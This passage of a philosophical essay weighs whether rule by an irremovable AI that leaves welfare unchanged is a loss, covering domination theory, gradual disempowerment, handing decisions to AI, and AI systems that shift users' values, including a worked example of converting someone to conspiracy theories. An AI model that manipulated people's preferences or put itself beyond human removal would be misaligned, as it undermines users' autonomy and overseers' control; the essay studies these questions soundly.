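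He relies on Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, which belongs to a republican tradition going back to Rome. On the more familiar view that Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, you are free as long as nobody stops you from doing what you want. Pettit thinks this misses what is wrong with having a kind master. A slave whose master never interferes can do as she likes, but only because he lets her. On Pettit's definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it has

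- the capacity to interfere,
- on an arbitrary basis,
- in certain choices that the other is in a position to make.

Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful party to take account of the interests and opinions of the people affected. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) applies the theory to social media algorithms and explains that it separates freedom from non-interference in two ways. A slave is unfree even if her master leaves her alone, and she will probably adapt her behaviour to what he would like. Someone who locks an alcoholic's drinks cupboard interferes with him but doesn't dominate him, and he may be glad of it.

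Sparrow argues that a friendly AI's power over people would be arbitrary even though it would interfere with them only in their own interests, just as a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Power over people is compatible with their freedom only if they can contest it effectively when they think it has stopped serving their interests. In a republic, citizens can challenge the government in public debate and, if they fail to convince it, check its power, ultimately by overthrowing it.

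Sparrow accepts that AI can be a useful tool for pursuing goals people have chosen. But a superintelligence that asked people what they wanted and then did it, as a civil service might, would listen only because it wanted to. People who study friendly AI generally assume that a superintelligence could defeat any human attempt to limit its power, which is why they care so much about its motives.

Sparrow thinks people would not be free even if the AI were guaranteed never to want to harm anyone, because it still could if it wanted to. To preserve human freedom, the AI would have to be *unable* to act against humanity's interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and is unsure whether a system with built-in limits on its desires would count as an agent. If the AI's motives could never change,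 any mistake in its idea of what is good for people would also be permanent.

Sparrow also uses Pettit's eyeball test, by which free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, even if some are rich and others poor. People could not meet a superintelligence on these terms. They would have reason to flatter it, as pets try to please their owners, and they might find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it would react.

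Fear and flattery are poor grounds for objecting to World A, because the welfare figures already include any harm they do to people's lives. The test can also give the wrong answer. In Greaves's example of a dictatorship that has secretly become permanent, people might look officials in the eye confidently because they don't know that they can no longer remove those officials. Sparrow's more basic claim is that depending on another's goodwill is a bad status, whether or not it frightens anyone. He allows that people might sometimes be justified in agreeing to become an AI's pets, but thinks they should see that prospect as a threat.

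Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose work Hamilton discusses, argue that rule by algorithm could reduce domination, partly because an algorithm has no will and so can't dominate anybody. They add that the algorithm mustn't simply pass on its creators' will, and that citizens need equal influence over the officials who use it. If World A's AI has no will and obeys no one, the ten people there live under something like a constitution that nobody can amend. They would be disenfranchised but not dominated, so Sparrow's argument would not apply to them.

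### Luck's reply

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument roughly as follows.

- L1: We should want to be free.
- L2: If we should want to be free, we shouldn't want anything to dominate us.
- L3: If we shouldn't want anything to dominate us, we shouldn't want a friendly superintelligence to exist.
- L4: So we shouldn't want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

L3 rests on the claim that even a friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in people's choices. Luck thinks a great deal depends on whether the argument works, because if even a friendly superintelligence would be bad, there is no need to estimate how likely it is to be friendly. Similarly, people board planes despite a small risk of a crash because they expect to arrive safely, but if the best they could hope for was to survive a hijacking, they could refuse to board without asking about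 the odds.

He then replaces the superintelligence with God. He mostly uses Richard Swinburne's conception of God as an agent who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne holds that such a being would also be perfectly good, because it would know which action was best and nothing irrational would keep it from acting on that knowledge. The comparison requires only that God has at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the AI and could interfere in human affairs, even if God never does.

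If Sparrow's argument works, a parallel argument shows that we shouldn't want God to exist. Many people do want God to exist, including some nonbelievers. Luck looks for a difference between the two arguments that would let these people accept Sparrow's conclusion about AI but reject the one about God, and finds none.

- God would interfere only for good reasons, but Sparrow denies that good intentions prevent domination.
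- God might consult people before acting, but they could not overthrow God if they disagreed.
- Sparrow doubts that a being with built-in limits on its desires is an agent. But a perfectly good God is incapable of immoral desires, and people don't usually think that this makes God any less of an agent.
- Nobody could look God in the eye as an equal.

Luck also points out that Pettit, after describing his ideal republic, wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain it.

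Luck's solution, in the final part of the paper, is to reject L1. He imagines two futures. In the first, people have a friendly superintelligence that can't act against their interests. They use it to transform themselves, become decadent, and decide to protect their luxury by attacking any alien civilisation that might rival them. Eventually they destroy or dominate all other sentient life. The second future is the same, except that the AI can act against human interests when that is appropriate, and it stops the attack. This AI dominates humanity, but Luck thinks the second future is clearly better.

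He concludes that we should want to be optimally free rather than as free as possible. An ideal ruler would leave people as much freedom as it could while remaining able to interfere when that was right. Preventing some harm wouldn't always justify interfering. It would be worth the loss of freedom to stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not to stop her from scolding the child a little too harshly.

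Luck supports his view with Anca Gheaus's account of parents, who can interfere in their children's choices in ways the children can't control. Gheaus argues that without this power parents couldn't give children the care and intimacy they need, so they should keep it but dominate their children as little as possible. Luck recognises that adults don't need looking after in the same way. He uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible, and he isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right sort of ruler.

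### Does any premise fail?

The parallel with God won't persuade everyone. Thomas Nagel wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hoped there was no God. Someone who shares that hope can accept both arguments.

God and a friendly superintelligence may also differ in a way that Luck doesn't discuss. In Pettit's 1997 definition, power is arbitrary if nothing forces it to track the interests of the people affected. If God is good by nature, and goodness requires respect for those interests, then God has to respect them, whereas a superintelligence that merely happens to be friendly does not. But Luck also uses Pettit's later definition, on which interference is arbitrary if the person affected doesn't control it, and by that standard God does dominate people. A defender of the later definition needs to explain why control matters even when good treatment is guaranteed, which is also the main question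 about World A.

L1 is false if it means that we should want freedom no matter what we must give up for it. Luck's two futures show this, and Sparrow's own concession about pets implies it. If L1 means only that freedom gives us one reason among others, Luck's examples don't refute it. But then Sparrow can conclude at most that we have a reason not to want a friendly superintelligence, and the benefits might outweigh that reason.

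This is a good reply to Sparrow's argument if that argument is against ever building such an AI, but it doesn't help the separation claim. The AI's power prevents an atrocity in Luck's second future, but in World A it leaves everyone no better or worse off. If domination is even slightly bad, nothing in World A makes up for it, so World A is worse than today. A defender of the separation claim therefore has to hold that domination isn't bad at all when it leaves people's lives unaffected. Luck doesn't argue for that, and he describes the people in his second future as having lost some freedom.

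### Standing as equals

Elizabeth Anderson offered a different way of objecting to powerful rulers in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999). She argued that egalitarians should aim to end oppression and create a community whose members relate to one another as equals, instead of trying to compensate people for bad luck. On this view, called relational equality, a lord and a servant can be unequal even if both have a welfare level of 5, because the lord gives orders and the servant obeys. Views about distributing welfare can't account for this inequality because they compare only welfare levels.

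Niko Kolodny used a similar idea to defend democracy in *Rule Over None II* (2014). If some people have more say than others over what everybody must do, they stand above the others, and an equal say is a way to prevent that. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he distinguished complaints about being worse off than one could be from complaints about being set beneath another person. He thought people who object to hierarchy often mean the second. If that complaint can be justified even when nobody's life goes worse, it may be a reason to reject premise 2.

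People in World A may not be able to make this complaint. None of the ten people there stands above any other, and whether they stand below the AI depends on what the AI is. If people can have social relations with it, they now have a superior. If it is more like an elaborate set of rules, they may have no more reason to feel inferior to it than to the weather.

The next table compares World A with three other arrangements. Everyone's welfare is 5 in all of them.

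| Who makes public decisions? | Is humanity disenfranchised? | Is anyone dominated? | Are the ten equals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten, through elections | No | No, if they share control of the government equally | Yes |
| An AI that nobody can remove (World A) | Yes | All ten, if the AI has a will of its own | Yes, with one another |
| One of the ten, through an obedient AI | No | The other nine | No |
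| An AI that the ten can vote to dismiss | No | No, if it would really go | Yes |

The four premises imply that these arrangements are equally good. Bales says that humanity still has influence when a single dictator decides everything, so the third arrangement, surprisingly, does not count as disenfranchisement. His concept is therefore a poor guide to what the other nine have to complain about. They might reasonably prefer World A, where nobody they know gives them orders.

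*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* defends rule by a few people who control a loyal superintelligence. It argues that complete security and truthful advice would probably make such rulers better people, and puts the risk of very bad outcomes at 1–10%. Someone who believes in relational equality could accept both claims and still object to rule by a few.

Philosophers have long disputed whether democracy has any value beyond its results. Richard Arneson and other instrumentalists think we should choose a political system purely by how well it works. Arneson points out that a vote is a share of power over other people, and he denies that anyone has a right to such power unless it leads to good results. If the AI in World A governs exactly as well as the ten people did, an instrumentalist has no reason to want elections back.

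On the other side, Thomas Christiano argues that people disagree about justice and are all liable to favour their own interests, and that giving everybody an equal say publicly treats them as equals despite this. According to Hamilton, Pettit instead values democracy because it protects people from domination. On this view, democracy is a means to something other than welfare.

World A is awkward for anyone who thinks democracy is valuable only because it gives people an *equal* say. Its ten people have an equal say, since none of them has any. To prefer the elections, one has to believe it is good for people to have some real share in governing themselves. Instrumentalists can ask what is good about that share if it improves no one's life and leads to the same decisions.

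### Would the good lives last?

Many people object to World A because they doubt that lives in it would stay good. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states have served people largely because they needed them. Businesses needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can fill these roles, institutions will lose much of their reason to look after people, and those that still do may fall behind their competitors. Losses in one area can also cause losses in another, for example if people with less economic power have less influence on politics. People might lose control permanently, even if no AI ever set out to take power.

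*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* describes a related argument by Subramanyam Sahoo (2026). People delegate more and more to AI because it is more efficient than they are. As Krook also predicts, they then lose their own abilities, which makes further delegation harder to resist. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* says humans would be unlikely to survive for long after losing control in this way.

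This is an instrumental objection, about what the loss of influence will lead to, so it is compatible with all four premises.

Bales gives some reasons to doubt that the danger is this great. AI systems that could benefit from human labour might find that trade uses fewer resources and is safer than force, as countries often do. Systems so advanced that they had nothing to gain or fear from people would have little reason to control them, but would also have one less reason not to harm them. Bales thinks the case for expecting radical disempowerment depends on speculative claims about the goals and abilities of future AI systems.

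Tom Davidson replied to Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes. He argues that even if people stop earning wages, some will still own capital, and people can tax what AI systems earn. AI may produce most of the culture, but people with money will still determine the demand for it. Political leaders and the heads of AI companies will have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they are about to lose control. Davidson therefore expects a small number of people to end up with power, unless the AI systems are misaligned. He guesses that everyone losing power despite solving alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

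This isn't very reassuring for most people, since they could lose their influence either way. But Davidson also questions whether handing over decisions is bad. He thinks humans are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that it could be a grave mistake not to let aligned AI take over. In his view, what matters is that the AI's decisions are good for people or are what they would have wanted. These two standards can conflict. If the ten people in World A would rather make worse decisions themselves, good decisions by the AI meet the first standard but not the second.

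*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) likewise recommends giving AI most high-stakes decisions once it is aligned, coherent and well tested. The AI should be able to revise its values in response to moral arguments, so that the handover doesn't lock in the values people have now.

Keeping AI under human control also has risks. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) reports results suggesting that an AI designed to obey human authorities, even against its own considered judgement, is more likely to help people who want to misuse it. According to the same paper, a very capable AI with good character would still pose a serious existential risk, though it wouldn't necessarily seek to reduce human well-being.

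### Separating risk from domination

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that World A's ruler will turn hostile and permanently reduce everyone's welfare to 0. The period of good lives then lasts an average of 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 years, with a 50% chance of ending within 69 years. The next table gives the expected welfare of the ten people and their successors over the first thousand years if the population stays at ten. A one-off risk is the chance that the ruler is hostile from the start, with no risk of the ruler turning hostile later.

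| Risk that the ruler is or becomes hostile | Chance that lives are still good after 100 years | Expected total over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 37% | about 5,000 |
| 0.1% every year | 90% | about 31,600 |
| 10% once | 90% | 45,000 |
| 1% once | 99% | 49,500 |
| None | 100% | 50,000 |

A welfarist can therefore count the AI's rule as an enormous loss, even though nobody has yet suffered from it. If welfare is expected to stay at 5 for only a century, World A is worse than a safe version of today. Nor is it enough to say that a ruler is 99% safe, because with these figures a 1% risk run once reduces the expected total by a hundredth, while the same risk run every year reduces it by nine tenths.

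Elected governments could end just as badly. If the chance of that were 0.5% each year, good lives under them would last 200 years on average. An AI with an annual risk of 1% would have to raise people's welfare from 5 to 10 to match the elected governments' expected total welfare in the long run. But an AI with an annual risk of 0.1% would produce five times that total with everyone still at 5. A welfarist who believed these figures would have to support that AI's rule, as Davidson might.

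At 0%, only the objections that don't depend on results remain. Pettit and Sparrow would still prefer an AI that people could remove to one that they couldn't, even if both were certain to always govern equally well. Welfarists would have no preference.

Some philosophers who reject Pettit's theory think that most of what he says about the kind master is really about risk. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that the slave is less free than she looks, even in the ordinary sense, because she probably can't combine certain actions, such as insulting her master and then going on living in peace. Kramer imagined a gentle giant who could easily subjugate his neighbours but prefers to live alone in the hills. Kramer thinks the giant's strength doesn't make his neighbours unfree if there is practically no chance that he will interfere with them.

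They would be unfree by Sparrow's test, since the giant could interfere if he wanted to. But hardly anyone has ever been free by that test. Thomas Simpson argued in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that in any society, enough people acting together could overpower any one person. In today's version of the invented world, nine of the ten people could do this to the tenth. A republican can answer that the nine aren't a single agent until they organise, but that gives the tenth little reassurance if they could organise easily.

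The gentle giant example is a good reason to doubt that unused power is bad when there is no chance that anyone will use it. World A differs in an important way, because the giant leaves his neighbours to run their own affairs, while the AI decides the laws, taxes and public works that ten people have to live with every day. Even if they neither feared the AI nor had reason to, they could still want to make some of those decisions themselves.

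## Judging a world in which people's values have changed

World D casts doubt on Premise 4, that welfare before and after a change can be compared on one scale. The ten people there have gone from 5 to 6 in welfare, but they have also come to want and admire different things. The two scores may therefore reflect different standards, just as a student who gets 5 from one examiner and 6 from another hasn't necessarily done better the second time.

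How serious this is depends on the theory of welfare. A hedonist only has to compare how pleasant the two lives are, whatever the people living them admire. An objective list theorist can apply one list to both worlds, though the people of World D might draw up a different one. Desire theorists have the most trouble, because they measure welfare by what people want, and that has changed.

### Learning not to want things

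In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are unripe. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster uses the fox to ask why we should judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants if people adjust their wants to what they can get. A utilitarian who counts satisfied wants would see no loss in denying the fox grapes it doesn't want. But the fox stopped wanting them only because it was convinced it couldn't have them. Elster calls such preferences adaptive.

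Suppose a woman wants ten things and has four of them. If she stops wanting five of the six she lacks, she has four of the five things she still wants. Her share of satisfied desires has risen from 40% to 80%, but nothing else in her life has improved.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes the real case of Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala, India. Women there did heavy work for less pay than men and had no prospect of promotion. Jayamma didn't complain, and apparently didn't think she had been wronged. If welfare is getting what one wants, the low pay harmed her mainly by limiting what she could buy, and the lack of promotion didn't harm her.

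Elster would ask how Jayamma came to be content. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, his concept refers only to an unconscious process of reacting to the discomfort of wanting what one can't have, and doesn't depend on an objective idea of well-being. Amartya Sen and Nussbaum are more concerned with the deprivation her contentment can hide. Sen argued that people in lasting hardship learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so a measure based on satisfaction understates their deprivation. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, concludes that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. Her list of central capabilities, the things people should be able to do and be, includes many that women have often not wanted for themselves.

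These criticisms don't always apply to the same people. If Jayamma had a sister who grew up expecting low pay and never wanted more, the sister, unlike the fox, would not have given up a desire. But Nussbaum would be just as worried about her.

The obvious objection is that it is disrespectful to tell Jayamma that her preferences don't count. According to a review of Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Khader wants outsiders to treat oppressed people as agents who make reasonable choices among limited options, and to avoid blaming their cultures for the limits. A woman who doesn't ask for a rise because her employer would sack her may understand her situation well.

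Nussbaum replies that policy should aim at capability and leave people free not to use it. Jayamma should have the chance of a better job, and she can turn it down. This works well for policy, but it doesn't help much in comparing worlds, where someone has to assign a number to how well Jayamma's life is going. If she says 6 and we write down 3, we have overruled her, even though we haven't forced anything on her. Writing down 6 implies that the unfair treatment hasn't made her life any worse. Breakey observes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few commentators are willing to say that such preferences don't matter at all. Most would presumably want a number between 3 and 6, but the idea of an adaptive preference doesn't determine which one.

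The same difficulty affects World A. Suppose its people wanted to govern themselves when the AI took over, but a generation later nobody wants to. A simple desire theory implies that people no longer lose anything by not governing themselves. It would imply the same if they had thought hard about self-government and decided that it was overrated.

### Becoming someone else

Values can also change when people's options widen. The philosopher L. A. Paul is interested in experiences that change a person both epistemically and personally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of having a first child. The change is epistemic because the parent learns what being a parent is like, which she could not have known beforehand, and personal because her core preferences and aims change. Tasting durian fruit for the first time normally brings about only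 the epistemic change.

Paul's critics think prospective parents know more than she allows. Someone may have brought up a much younger sibling, or watched friends become parents. And a choice can be rational even if the person making it has no idea what the experience will be like. If everyone who looks into a mystery box enjoys it but can't describe what they saw, it makes sense to look. Paul answers that people who rely on such reports aren't judging the experience for themselves, as she thinks they should when deciding what sort of life to lead.

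People deciding whether to bring about World D would be less informed than prospective parents, because they couldn't ask anyone who had lived in it. Even a perfect description of World D wouldn't solve the whole problem. Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. He may know exactly how comfortable he will be as a rich conservative, but he doesn't count that comfort as a benefit to himself.

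### How much each set of values should count

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, looks for a way to make such decisions. In one of his examples, Aneri is choosing between jobs as a conservation officer and a police officer. She values conformity only slightly more than self-direction, so she would now find police work frustrating. But police training would probably make her value conformity more, and the police job would then suit her slightly better than the conservation job suits her now.

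Pettigrew proposes that Aneri think of herself as a collective of past, present and future selves, and choose according to a weighted average of their values. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a post on the blog Open for Debate, he says that she owes her future selves some weight because her decision affects them, and that she may owe her past selves some if they made sacrifices for her. She may also be allowed to favour her present values a little. These duties leave "a lot of wiggle room". He says that societies face a similar problem when they try to shape the far future.

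Suppose that by present values today's world rates 7 and a later world rates 4, and by the values people will hold later, today's rates 3 and the later world 8. Let *w* now stand for the weight of present values, so that later values have a weight of 1 − *w*. Then

today = 7*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 4*w*,

later = 4*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 4*w*.

The two are equal when 8*w* = 5, so they tie at *w* = 5/8.

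| Weight of present values | Today's world | Later world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 6 | 5 |
| 5/8 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 6 |
| 0 | 3 | 8 |

The four ratings record how good each world is by each set of values, but they don't determine *w*. Two people can accept all four ratings and still disagree about which world is better because one thinks *w* is 3/4 and the other thinks it is 1/2. Asking people for the weight doesn't settle it either. If those with present values say 3/4 and those with later values say 1/4, we need another weight to average their answers.

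The weight on present values, *w*, could be set by the share of people who hold them. If ten people hold the present values and a thousand people over the following centuries hold the later ones, *w* is about 0.01. Almost any change would then count as an improvement if it lasted long enough and made people like the result. Giving each set of values equal weight sounds fairer, but it raises the same problem as giving equal weight to each item on an objective list, since two later generations with slightly different values could claim two shares.

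The ratings also need a common scale. Today's world is better by 3 points on present values and worse by 5 on later values. If later people give more extreme ratings, so that two of their points equal one of ours, the 5 becomes 2.5, and giving both sets of values equal weight favours today's world. Pettigrew proposes a way of matching the scales of different selves, but Paul doubts that such comparisons mean much. She also objects that he treats a person's future selves like strangers. That is less of a problem for societies, because most of the people in a later world will be other people.

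### Three ways to avoid the weighting

One answer is to use only present values, because they are the values of the people asking the question. This makes today's world better by 7 to 4. The main difficulty is that it treats every later change of mind as a mistake. If English people in 1700 had judged the present this way, many would have counted religious freedom and votes for women among its faults.

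If we use only the later values, the later world is better by 8 to 3, and the judgment has the advantage of reflecting the views of the people who live there. But then anyone who can change people's values can make almost any outcome count as a success. Later approval can be a poor guide even when nobody has interfered. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Deborah, faces a version of the non-identity problem. She has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high risk of an aggressive cancer at around forty, but a child conceived in three months' time would not face that risk. If she doesn't wait, she will probably love the child she has and be glad she had that one, but it would still be better to wait.

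The third answer is to judge by the values people would hold if they were well informed and had reflected carefully. It is the most attractive of the three because it can correct both sets of values. Its main difficulty is saying whose reflection counts and what makes reflection good. People from the two worlds might reflect equally carefully and still disagree. If Paul is right, nobody can fully understand both ways of life without having lived them, and living one first may change how a person reacts to the other. We could describe the ideal conditions for reflection more precisely, but we would need some values to choose those conditions.

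### Fear of the future

The economist Robin Hanson thinks much of what people fear about AI would happen anyway. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), on his blog Overcoming Bias, he assumes that human culture is very flexible, that it has changed at roughly the speed of technology and the economy, and that those will probably change more than fifty times faster within a century or so. He concludes that our descendants will soon have values very different from ours, even without AI. If "unaligned" means having values we would reject, they will be unaligned too, and some of us may live to see them in charge.

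In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson says hostility to AI comes partly from prejudice against metal minds and partly from "simply fear of change". He thinks people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming. He also expects AI systems to inherit many human values. Frank Lantz reports in *Tales from the Drift Wars* that when someone asked Hanson whether he was fine with anything, Hanson replied that he first wanted agreement that human values could change to any degree, and that people could then ask what to do about it.

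A commenter on his blog objected that people can welcome new technology in general and still fear that superhuman AI will wipe them out. That is a good reply about extinction, but it doesn't help someone who objects to how people have changed in a world where they survive and live well.

Hanson argues in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) that AIs are our descendants, because most of what shapes human behaviour is now cultural and AIs will inherit it. He says natural selection favours instincts that favour one's descendants, even very different ones. But that is no reason to think the descendants' values are good. Selection also favours having as many surviving children as possible, and few people feel obliged to do that.

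A better reply to Hanson is that some changes of value are losses and some result from manipulation. If competition rewards people who don't care about their friends, friendship might lose its importance without anyone finding a reason to value it less. Someone could regret this without being afraid of change as such, and might be delighted if people came to care more about foreigners or animals. But Hanson can fairly ask how she tells the losses from the improvements, since a great deal of past change in values came from conquest and economic pressure, and she presumably accepts many of the values that resulted.

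### Systems that change what people want

AI systems make the question more pressing because some can influence the preferences they are supposed to serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this with a model in which a person's way of evaluating outcomes can change at every step. In one example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. By his original values, the first showing is worth −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each further showing is then worth 100 to him. After three steps the total is 100, so a system that maximises Bob's total satisfaction, scoring each step by the values he holds at the time, will convert him.

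They compare eight objectives for such a system, three of which resemble the answers above. If the system uses Bob's initial values and he already believes in conspiracies, it will keep him believing in them, and even pull him back if he changes his mind. If it uses his final values, it can influence him without restriction. They argue that a standard way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished responses, resembles this second objective. A third objective treats one set of values as correct, and somebody has to choose that set.

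Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule that a system's policy should be at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values the person might come to hold. The rule forbids bringing about the later world in the worked example, because that world is worse by present values. In Bob's case, it permits only doing nothing. It would presumably also have forbidden talking slave owners out of their belief in slavery.

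We can't tell from the numbers whether the influence is objectionable. If Bob hated exercise and the system got him to love it, the numbers could be the same, yet many people would call that help.

Later research has looked at actual conversations. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. A chatbot then tried to lower ratings above five and raise ratings below five. Among the 47 people who returned for a follow-up two weeks later, the ratings it had tried to lower averaged 7.5 before the conversation, 7.0 after it and 6.8 at the follow-up. Among the 26 with ratings it had tried to raise, the average went from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings of acts discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly changed.

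The sample was small, and a rating of one manager is very different from a person's moral values. Because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle, some of the change in ratings could be the usual tendency of extreme answers to become less extreme, though Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled this out. Their evidence that people didn't notice the influence is indirect, since they infer it from people finding both chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

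Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They looked for cases in which the assistant might distort users' beliefs, make value judgements for them, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, potential distortion of beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave above-average approval to those with moderate or severe potential for these problems. Yet some people who had sent messages drafted by the assistant later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me", and a developer who trained the assistant only on user ratings would miss that regret.

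A system that learns about each user could do this more deliberately. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts people's preferences towards somebody's commercial or political goals and then appears to give them what they want.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws a common distinction between manipulation, which influences people without their full awareness or understanding, and rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people authentically endorse what they come to believe. This distinction fits the clear cases, but many changes in people's values involve neither. Parents, for example, come to love their children without being persuaded by an argument or manipulated.

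Another possible test is whether people later endorse the change. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a government may nudge people towards a choice if the people would approve by their own standards. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses a worry that Paul and Sunstein later raised, that if a nudge leads to an experience that changes people's values, they may approve of the nudge only because the experience changed them. The people of World D could approve of their new values for the same reason.

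We might instead protect whatever values people already have. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support users' control over their own lives, deducts points when an assistant pressures a user to abandon a stated value or steers them with unsolicited counterarguments. This rule is sensible for a product that talks to millions of strangers, but it is too strict as a general account of legitimate value change, because friends who offer unwelcome arguments often help us.

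A more promising idea, considered in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025), is to define manipulation by indifference rather than trickery. I would apply this to changes of value by asking whether the influence depended on the new values having some merit. An honest teacher would stop if she discovered she was wrong. A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction would convert him to conspiracy theories or to exercise, whichever satisfied him more.

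This test needs some care. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* warns that an indifference test might classify every generative AI system as manipulative, because such systems produce text without regard to its truth. Hanson is right that plenty of ordinary cultural change also fails the test, including much that came from fashion, conquest or advertising. But that seems to me a reason to be more suspicious of those changes rather than less suspicious of AI. Those changes have often been tolerable because people still met others who lived differently, could argue with them, and sometimes changed their minds back.

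This affects how much we can learn from the figures in World A. Suppose its AI also runs the schools and is everybody's closest adviser, and all ten people rate their lives at 5. Their ratings are better evidence if they have heard the case against the AI from someone it doesn't control. A defender of the separation claim can accept this, because it concerns how to find out people's welfare, or which of their values should measure it. But she can't then settle the welfare figures before asking who holds power.

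## What farming, industry and economic growth did to welfare

Farming, industry and modern economic growth each changed who made decisions, who worked and which institutions people lived under. That makes them the best real cases for studying whether people can transform a society while their welfare stays level. No record of *W* exists for any past year, so researchers rely on bones, wages and survey answers.

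### Farming

People began farming about 12,000 years ago in the Near East and later took it up independently in several other regions. Their numbers grew enormously, but their skeletons suggest that their health generally got worse, although researchers had at first supposed that farmers must have been healthier than foragers. *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture* (Cohen and Armelagos 1984) collected studies from nineteen regions, mainly in North America, that used signs such as infections, injuries and dental disease to compare people's health before, during and after the change. A later review, quoted in Khan's *Grain, disease, and innovation*, found that health declined in 19 of the book's 21 societies. The review also covered research on height published since 1984, most of which showed people getting shorter as they relied more on crops.

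The likely causes are poorer food and more disease. According to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* (2021), early farmers faced a greater risk of famine, ate a narrower range of nutrients and caught more infections in their settlements. There were exceptions, including places where height stayed the same or briefly rose.

Recovery could be very slow. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, studied 407 adult skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and found stunted growth among early farmers, followed by about 6,000 years of gradual recovery. But farming may not explain every such trend. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) traces changes in growth and diet in the central Mediterranean over 30,000 years, before and after the transition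 to farming, and includes height estimates for 361 people.

Shorter people may also have had shorter ancestors. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* (2017) used ancient DNA to predict height and found that European hunter-gatherers were genetically tall, and that predicted height dropped sharply when farming arrived. To allow for this, Marciniak and colleagues (2022) compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights their genes predicted. Relative to earlier people, Neolithic farmers were about 3.8 cm shorter than predicted. When the researchers also adjusted for ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.8 cm, which could fairly easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.12).

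Damaged bones are ambiguous too. Wood and colleagues pointed out in *The Osteological Paradox* (1992) that a disease takes time to mark a skeleton, so someone with lesions may have been strong enough to survive an illness that quickly killed her neighbour. They also explained that the average age at death may fall because the birth rate has risen, since a population with more children has more child deaths.

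Even if the bones are a good guide to health, whether farming went well depends on whether we judge by total or average welfare. Settled life shortened the interval between births, as *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India* explains. Rough estimates put the world's population at around 5 million before farming and 250 million by the year 1, a fiftyfold increase. Total welfare would have fallen only if average welfare had dropped to less than a fiftieth of its earlier level, such as from 5 to below 0.1. So farming raised total welfare almost regardless of what the bones show, provided that farmers' lives were worth living at all. But it probably lowered average welfare for several thousand years, if health is a fair guide to welfare.

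The effect on the first generation of farmers is the hardest to judge, because in many places there wasn't a distinct first generation. Yuval Noah Harari called farming a "luxury trap". He argued that each generation made a small change that seemed to make its own life easier, and by the time the drawbacks were obvious there were too many people to go back to foraging. If he is right, each step towards farming could have gone well for the generation that took it and still left its descendants worse off than foragers. But in much of Europe, farmers arrived as migrants and largely replaced the foragers, for whom the change presumably went badly.

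### Industrial Britain

Historians have firmer evidence about industrialisation, because they can study wages, but they have disagreed about how it affected workers since Friedrich Engels described the misery of English workers in 1845. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson argued in 1983 that workers' wages, adjusted for prices, nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein replied in *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998) that the working-class standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s.

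Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, used Feinstein's wages to divide the period into two phases.

| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
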